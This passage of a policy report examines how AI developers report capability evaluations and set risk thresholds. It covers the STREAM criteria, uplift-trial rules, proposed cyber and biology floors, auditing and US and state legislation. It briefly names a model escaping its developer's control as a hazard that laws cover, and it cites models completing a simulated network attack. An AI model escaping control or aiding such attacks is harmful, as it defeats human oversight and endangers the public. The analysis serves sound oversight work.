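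| Interpretation | We keep the model at the lower level because we do not think it more likely than not that it has the ability. A score of 80% with one attempt would have changed our verdict. We gave this condition to a government institute before testing. Five reviewers had nine days to consider the results, and one disagreed because of the score with ten attempts. |

Both versions give the same score and risk level. Only readers of the second learn that the model did about as well as virologists, that Alder's test could not have ruled the ability out, and that the model would have passed the cut-off if Alder had counted ten attempts. They can then argue about whether one attempt or ten is the fairer measure for an amateur.

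The second version also makes Alder look worse, although its model and testing are the same. A developer that reports more gives its critics more to criticise, which is a good reason for a common standard. If only the most open company followed the standard, readers might conclude that its models were the most dangerous.

### How three reports from 2025 measured up

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers worked separately, recording which passages met each criterion and why. All three then discussed every judgement and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

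For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the reports met the criterion at least partly. For eight of those 16, at least one test met it fully. No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly.

Individual tests scored much lower than that combined figure. OpenAI's best-reported test, on faulty laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best, LAB-Bench, met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best two each met 5 of 19. These figures are a weak basis for ranking OpenAI above Anthropic, because the study may have swapped their totals. By STREAM's rules, 23 criteria should apply to a test with written answers and human scores, like OpenAI's, and 20 to a multiple-choice test with human scores, like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's result would be lowest either way.

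The companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and only the other two gave human scores. OpenAI explained clearly how it changed the protocol test from multiple choice to written answers, but it did not do the same for the virology test's format.

Copying would not have helped with the criteria nobody met, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating falsification conditions. The lack of a sample question matters most for tests outsiders can't see, such as Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether those questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, which makes it even harder to judge Anthropic's cut-off of 27 out of 33.

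The lack of falsification conditions is more surprising, because the companies seem to have had most of what they needed. OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance. Anthropic had published cut-offs for many of its tests and would only have had to add how they combined. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, without promising to apply it mechanically.

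The study has several limits. It covers three reports from a single season, and the researchers chose companies that were already among the most open. Only one researcher assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro before the group discussion. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers left out without its list to follow. A company that had tried to follow it might have done much better.

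All three researchers had also helped to write STREAM. They knew how they meant each criterion, but they were hardly neutral about whether the criteria were worth meeting, and they accept that reasonable people could score some of them differently. The finding on falsification conditions is safer than the exact counts, because Ho and Berg and Stein-Perlman had noticed much the same gap. (Stein-Perlman isn't fully independent either, since McCaslin and colleagues thank him for his feedback on STREAM.)

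Safety claims are also weakly supported outside the leading companies. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* checked 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, which runs many models through the same tests. About 38% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were. Most of these documents are very different from the long system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the percentages don't apply to those cards.

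### Who did the testing, and when the result lapses

A score of 60% is more reassuring if the testers had two months and a version of the model without refusals than if they had two days and the public version. STREAM covers the model version but includes little about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers also report their expertise and background, how the company chose and paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. The proposal applies to every kind of evaluation, so it is broader than STREAM but less detailed about any one test.

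They scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on a scale of 0 to 2 for each heading. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, 1.15 for how they evaluated it, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how testers were chosen and paid. Only three reports covered the last heading, and those mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human scores, not with the testers.

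Reporting also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44, while the whole sample ranged from 0.22 to 1.44. This suggests that much depends on who writes a report and what they think to include, which a checklist could fix fairly easily. But the scale is crude and measures only how much a report discloses, so testers who said that nobody had reviewed their work, and explained why, would get full marks for that heading.

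None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would stop being valid. Staufer and colleagues want testers to state what would invalidate their findings, such as the developer substantially retraining the model, changing other parts of the system, or putting it to a new use. STREAM's falsification conditions cover how results could have turned out differently at the time, but not changes after release. An auditable judgement needs both kinds of condition, because a claim that was right when published can be wrong a few months later. If OpenAI had stated what would invalidate its findings when it treated GPT-5 as High to be ready for future updates, readers would have known which updates required new tests.

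### A decision rule for uplift trials

STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials, although these are often the most direct evidence for a judgement about biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues give some preliminary advice on them and point developers to the rules for reporting clinical trials. The threshold exceedance framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 goes further by including a rule for interpreting the results. Before the trial begins, the researchers define who counts as a non-expert, which kinds and stages of attack the trial covers, and how large an uplift counts as material.

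Expert markers rate each plan on measures such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Gupta and colleagues call an uplift material if at least one measure improves by 10% or more of its range (ten points on a scale from 0 to 100). The improvement must also be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction divides the 5% by that number, so with 20 comparisons each result must reach the 0.25% level. Both conditions must hold for starting a plan with the model and for revising one.

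The requirement on size is lenient, and both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have met it easily in Anthropic's trial. But the rest of the rule is strict, since a model that greatly helped people start a plan but did nothing for people who already had one would not count. Such a case is plausible, because the researchers found significant effects in opposite directions in at least one field. The rule is therefore a rule-in criterion, and a developer would need a separate argument to conclude from a negative result that its model was safe.

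Gupta and colleagues also set supporting criteria, which were less informative. One was met if experts rated at least 10% of the model's conversations as equal to or better than an expert teacher's instruction. The model passed in all four fields, with 19% to 69% of conversations rated that highly, so this criterion couldn't separate the field with confirmed uplift from the others. The researchers conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models, and they expect scoring methods and cut-offs to need adjusting as models improve.

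A fixed rule is also useful when a test is repeated. After confirming the uplift for radiological weapons, the company trained the model further against that kind of misuse and updated its filters. It then repeated the test with the same criteria and found that the model no longer exceeded them. That result would have meant much less if the company had been free to choose a new cut-off. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of the retest, because the paper gives no figures for it.

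A decision rule can't fix a task that poorly represents the real danger. Several specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed about uplift trials were very doubtful about paper-only tasks like these. With this framework, outsiders can check whether the verdict follows from the experts' marks, but they still have to decide how much the marks show about a real attack.

### Secrets, cost and bad arguments

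Developers can object that a full report would help people who want to do harm, so STREAM lets them leave out dangerous details. They must then give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. They can also publish a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI has done.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, recommends giving the public enough information to interpret the results, trusted institutions more sensitive material, and developers the details of any weaknesses so that they can fix them. It also recommends keeping a large share of test questions private.

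The value of such a statement depends on what the outsider certifies. An institute might confirm only that it received the missing details, or it might confirm that they support the developer's conclusion, and readers could easily mistake the first for the second. Since the company usually chooses whom to ask, the report should also describe the outsider's relationship with the company, as Staufer and colleagues ask.

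A more practical objection is the workload, because developers often write system cards shortly before a release. A card with six tests could need up to 113 answers under STREAM (18 for each test and five for the verdict). But many of the answers take only a sentence or two, and developers can state shared details once for all the tests. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and say that they tried not to require much more work than a rigorous test already involves. Much of the text would also stay the same from one release to the next.

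Developers can do some of the work at a less busy time. For example, they should write down their falsification conditions weeks before the tests finish, because conditions written afterwards are less convincing. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reports could still be a real burden for small organisations. That is a better reason to give those organisations a shorter list than to excuse companies that spend billions of dollars on their models.

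A few criteria require more testing. Margins of error take little time or money to produce, but recruiting a dozen virologists to provide human scores takes far more of both. However, under STREAM a developer can leave out human scores if it explains why and offers another comparison, so no one has to delay a release to collect them.

The most serious objection is that a developer can report a bad argument in full. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests and conclusions are badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. For example, Anthropic could register the fivefold limit for its uplift trial in advance, then state and explain it in the model's card. It would earn full credit under the standard, even though participants may have had no way to reach that limit.

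However, outsiders found that flaw only because Anthropic published both the limit and the control group's score. They can't look for a similar mistake in OpenAI's biology cut-offs from the same period, because OpenAI didn't publish them. Full reporting lets other people find bad arguments, though it doesn't prevent them. There may not always be someone willing to look, since much of this checking has depended on Stein-Perlman and a few small groups.

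Companies may also treat the score as the goal. A report with twenty-two vague answers and one clear one could look better on a chart than a shorter report that explained precisely what would have changed the verdict. Readers who want to know whether they can check a judgement should therefore look at the criteria on cut-offs and falsification before the total.

### System cards in 2026 and tests of cyber ability

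There is little sign that developers have adopted STREAM for their 2026 system cards, or that anyone has published a new comparison like the one by Reed and colleagues. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the comparison for later models, and thought that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain some of what STREAM requires, such as the control group's scores in its newer virology trial. But the company's move towards overall assessments makes the criterion on falsification more important and harder to meet. For automated AI research, Anthropic could meet it by stating how large a rise in its staff's output, over what period, would have changed its verdict.

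STREAM hasn't been formally extended to cyber ability either, as far as the published versions show. McCaslin and colleagues thought this would be fairly straightforward, and many of the criteria would transfer with little change. The existing criteria would already require developers to describe the tools they gave the model and how they defined success on tasks with many steps, identify the exact version they tested, and estimate how its abilities differed from those of the released version. These details would have made it easier to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

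The criteria on cut-offs would help even more in cybersecurity. For o3, OpenAI would have had to state what success rate on hacking challenges would have changed its verdict, or say that the challenges had little influence on it. Some details would need more protection than in biology benchmarks, since a transcript of a successful attack might reveal an unfixed flaw. In those cases, outsiders who had seen the transcripts could provide statements instead.

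Even a perfect system card usually comes too late to inform outsiders about a model while only the developer's staff are using it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The guide proposes a single format for reports on internal use, which companies could submit under the laws of California and New York and the EU's code of practice.

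## Common thresholds, outside evaluators and legal duties

If Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, both met every criterion of STREAM, readers could see why one kept its model at the lower risk level and the other didn't. But the two similar models would still be at different levels, and nobody could make either company reconsider. Some researchers and lawmakers want to take part of the decision away from developers. They propose thresholds that apply to every company, outside evaluators who check developers' risk judgements, and laws that require one or both.

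### A common minimum

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a method for setting common thresholds. They want a minimum threshold, which they call a floor, and a single procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. A company could still set stricter thresholds, and it would be under less pressure to relax them because even its laxest competitor would have to add safeguards once that competitor's model reached the floor.

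For misuse, the researchers convert thresholds into expected harm so that they can compare thresholds that describe an ability with those that describe damage. In cyber, they start from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then work out how much more harm people would do with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

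For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without the model and 20% more with it, or 16 million extra. If 12% of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the model adds $19.2 billion of harm a year. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm from each success, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from UK AISI's practice network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion.

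This total assumes that anyone can use the model through the company's service. For other kinds of release, the researchers multiply the harm by a factor for how much attackers could use the model compared with public access. The factor is 2 for published weights, because people can copy the model freely and remove its safeguards. For a service limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for states, which could pose as legitimate customers.

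| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
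| Only the company's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with $1 billion a year. They take that number from California's and New York's laws, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

### How much the estimate can support

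The researchers acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves, other than the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate. They also set the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the sum is not evidence that the figures are right.

The researchers make only one strong claim, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, or if there are large errors in the other inputs. At the central estimate, the total would fall to $1 billion only if the estimated number of extra attacks were 68 times too high, which would mean phishing rose by about 0.3% instead of 20%. The researchers are much less sure that limiting a model to vetted customers would keep the harm below $1 billion, because that result depends on their guesses about how well the checks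 work.

However, $1 billion is a very low threshold for a yearly total. The legal definition concerns a single incident, as the researchers acknowledge, but their estimate adds up a year of attacks. Nearly three quarters of the estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where each attack does little damage. Any tool that raised the assumed cost of cybercrime by just 0.2% would reach $1 billion.

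The estimate also does little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the same calculation gives $49.9 billion. By this measure, the harm from public access to many older models was already about fifty times the reference, and the ability that set Mythos Preview apart added only about a third to it.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. UK AISI's network had no active defenders, and when the researchers multiply the chances of success at each stage of a comparable attack, they get 8.4%. They don't resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion, which wouldn't change their main conclusion.

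The estimate leaves out attacks that defenders could prevent with AI, which raises it. If defenders prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing and other common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts, which lowers the estimate by leaving out any help the model gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway.

The calculation is more useful for setting safeguards than for setting thresholds. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. Auditors could test this by measuring, for example, how often the company's identity checks accept false customers and how often users get around its monitoring. A company that says it offers only "trusted access" would then have to show how many attackers it keeps out.

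### The test behind the cyber floor

The researchers use UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack, rather than the dollar estimate, to decide when a model reaches the lowest floor. A model reaches it if it can complete the whole attack at all. In the results they collected, no model had done this before April 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then both did.

This floor would have fixed one of the clearest inconsistencies of 2026 by requiring both OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards, including a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber level, so the result required no action under that policy.

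Models do better when they can use more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The researchers therefore propose fixing the limit at 100 million and giving every model the same tools. A model that fails under these conditions could still succeed for an attacker who used more tokens.

They also don't want the verdict to depend on one lucky attempt, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success meets this requirement, however many attempts are made. For one success in ten, the lower end is about 0.3%. The verdict therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and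 in fifty attempts about 92% of the time. The researchers do want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but every company would need to use the same number. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the floor by testing less.

The researchers propose higher floors for finding flaws in real software and for breaking into well-defended systems. They name tests that could help measure these abilities but don't set the scores a model would need to reach those floors. Two companies' models had already passed the lowest floor by April, so developers and regulators now need scores for the higher floors more than they need the score for the lowest.

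### Why biology gets no number

The same formula works poorly for biological weapons. Police and security companies record huge numbers of cyber attacks, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Experts can still estimate how likely a hypothetical amateur would be to get through each stage of a biological attack, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to check those estimates against.

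Anterola and colleagues also looked for a biology test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network, but found none. Such a test would have to be hard enough for current models, accepted by people outside the company that made it, and broad enough to cover the whole process. Question sets cover only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it, but other researchers can't repeat them.

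They do describe the floor they would like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and thousands of computer simulations would combine these estimates. A model would reach the floor if the 90th percentile of the results was above a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. The developer would therefore have to act once there was a 10% chance that the model exceeded the limit. This would set the burden of proof openly and in the same way for every company, which no developer's framework does now.

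The model would also have to help with the practical stages that currently stop most people. Otherwise, it could reach the floor by giving excellent advice about the easy stages. Nobody has produced the expert estimates for the practical stages, although a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk also covers far smaller disasters than most of the companies' biology thresholds do, starting at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a common minimum standard copied the companies' wording, a model could meet it and still pose a catastrophic risk under the legal definition.

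### The pace of AI research

For automated AI research, the proposed floor is a model causing AI progress to run at five times its normal pace for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Five times the normal pace for three months produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's criterion, double the normal pace for a year, also produces 12 extra months. The two thresholds are equal only if OpenAI's "several months" means three and both companies start from the same baseline.

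Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and compare a company's new model with its own best model from at least three months earlier. For Mythos Preview, they used Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. They based the normal pace on the step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days. Anthropic's progress was therefore about 2.7 times the normal pace (357 ÷ 134). Mythos Preview did not reach the floor, which would have required a score of about 175.

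That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because 2.7 times is more than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic also requires the equivalent of two years' progress in one year, and a plausible case that automation caused much of it, so the result doesn't show that the company had met its threshold. But in those 134 days it had made about 60% of the extra progress that either threshold requires. The researchers chose the five-times threshold because reaching it takes a more capable model, so every company could accept it more easily.

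The estimate of the normal pace is also rough, because it rests on two models whose scores the researchers read from a chart. And the index can't show why progress sped up, so a company could cross the threshold without any automation by buying far more computing power. The researchers reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model.

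A company could also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had waited twice as long to release Mythos Preview, the same model would have shown progress at only 1.3 times the normal pace, even though Anthropic's staff could have been using it in the meantime. The researchers would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

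### What the law requires so far

Nobody can enforce such floors yet. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weaker framework than its competitors have. A company with lax thresholds therefore runs less legal risk than one with strict ones. Before SB 53 became law, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the bill would also require companies to disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and share internal assessments in confidence.

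*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes this as a deliberate choice. Lawmakers knew too little about the risks to set good rules, so they let companies design their own practices, required them to disclose evidence and assigned government bodies to verify it. The evidence is supposed to help lawmakers write better rules later.

A year after SB 53 passed, California was still making basic decisions about how to apply it, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The second decision matters most for risk levels. If the state accepts a framework that promises to guard against "severe" harm without defining it, officials will have little to verify. Singer and colleagues also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluating models and to make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents.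 (Two people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Other states have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois has adopted a similar framework in Senate Bill 315. A shared definition of harm helps, but developers who agree that killing 50 people is catastrophic can still disagree about whether a model makes such deaths more likely.

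In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can sign a Code of Practice under the AI Act. The Code goes further than California's law on method by requiring signatories to model and estimate their systems' severe risks with "state of the art" techniques. But it doesn't define these techniques, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement among experts on what they are. The established methods come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a model that people use for almost anything. A regulator would therefore find it hard to prove that a signatory's method was too weak.

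Developers don't have an official example framework to copy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but METR leaves some sections as placeholders and warns that the example may not fully comply.

A California state agency recommended stricter rules in November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Safety standards would be mandatory, and licensed outside organisations would turn them into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their full findings. The state could order a company to stop a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the company could challenge the order in court afterwards. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature approves them.

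Other governments are moving towards mandatory evaluation but have not settled on thresholds. Australia announced in November that it would require developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not specified which companies or models the rules will cover. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says the gaps in the country's rules include definitions of harm and acceptable risk, and independent verification of safety claims.

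### Proposals in Washington

The US government has a process for testing new AI models, but outsiders can't learn much from it. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and the White House finished its testing framework by early August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was confidential as of September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process productive. The tests may well have been good, but outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet.

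Anthropic has been showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. The October reports about it all rely on Politico's reporting. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and "imminent". The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could block it.

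Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers as California's law, but uses them to limit when the government may step in. In California's law, they define the risks that a developer has to manage, so a lower number would mean wider duties. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", which limits government intervention further. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon over the course of a year might meet every company's biology threshold without posing an imminent risk.

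None of the reports on the draft mentions how probable the harm would have to be. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $200 million, but the possible harm would be far above the limit. A judge who considered the expected harm would let the model run, while one who considered the possible harm might stop it. Most of the companies' frameworks don't specify a probability either.

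The limit also seems to apply to one model at a time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million would fall below it. Ten companies could each release such a model, and the government could not use the limit to block any of them.

Under the draft, developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which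 would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal with no legal force, would replace the companies' separate risk levels with hazard levels set by the government, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write them together within six months. The proposal's opening pages name no author or sponsor, so it's hard to tell how much political support it has.

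The proposal is based on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. These comparisons are imperfect because an inspector can weigh nuclear material or identify a virus, whereas the abilities a model shows depend on who tests it and how. Government scientists would face the same lack of evidence in biology that Anterola and colleagues did. Six months is too short to repeat even one large laboratory trial, but the scientists could write clear definitions in that time.

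Congress could avoid the problem by using an easily measured threshold. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have required government testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Training compute is a sensible way to decide which models to test but a poor way to decide which are dangerous, because developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

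### Who checks the checkers

All of these schemes need people who can examine a model and the company behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. A good audit today can therefore catch mistakes in a company's reasoning much more reliably than it can catch a company hiding evidence.

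They also want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm that a company correctly applied the ones it chose. For example, an auditor who checked only the arithmetic in Anthropic's uplift trial would have agreed that Claude Opus 4 was below the old fivefold limit, even though perhaps no model could have reached that limit.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This condition rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator that a developer hires every year might still worry that one harsh verdict could cost it many years of fees.

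Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between the two sides. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One obvious option is for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself. (Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations such as METR that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in how this turns out, although they would also bear the cost of stricter rules.)

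Government evaluators don't depend on fees from developers, but they can face political pressure. They may not publish their reasoning either, as the White House's confidential framework shows. A report from any evaluator that gives only "passed" or "failed" would leave readers no better informed than a system card that gives only a risk level.

### One scale or several

A common scale would let customers and governments directly compare similar models, such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A company could not get a lower risk level by defining the level differently, and would have more difficulty moving its threshold shortly before a model crossed it.

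The main danger is that every company could make the same mistake. Suppose three companies have similar, dangerous models, and each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If they use three independent tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and a company whose test caught it could warn the other two. If they all use the same test, the chance is 20%. Real tests are less independent, since companies already share several of them. Still, a flaw in UK AISI's simulated network would matter much more if every company's judgement of cyber risk depended on it.

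The proposed floor allows companies to keep their own tests alongside the common one and add safeguards if either gives a worrying result. But a company under time pressure might stop running tests that the law doesn't require, so a regulator would have to ask for both.

A low floor can also discourage companies from setting stricter thresholds, because a company that did so might find it hard to justify the extra delay to its investors. The AI-research floor is low by design, since the researchers looked for a line that all three leading companies had already accepted. However, companies have weakened their commitments even without a floor, and the cyber floor would have bound Anthropic, whose own policy had no cyber threshold.

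A federal law could more directly turn minimum requirements into maximum ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so states could not add stricter rules in those areas. Anthropic argued in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. It is debatable whether the draft is strong enough to justify limiting that authority, since the government could intervene only in extreme cases. A federal law that set minimum duties and let states add to them would avoid this problem, but companies would have to comply with several sets of rules.

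Governments could also require a common test without a common threshold. Alder and Birch would have to run the same test under the same conditions and publish the results, but each could decide how much risk to accept. This suits a field where people agree on how to measure an ability but not on where to set the limit. In cyber, a shared test exists and a shared minimum looks achievable. In biology, a single numerical threshold would mostly commit every company to the same guess, so it would be better to start with common definitions and pay for the laboratory trials that could support a number later.
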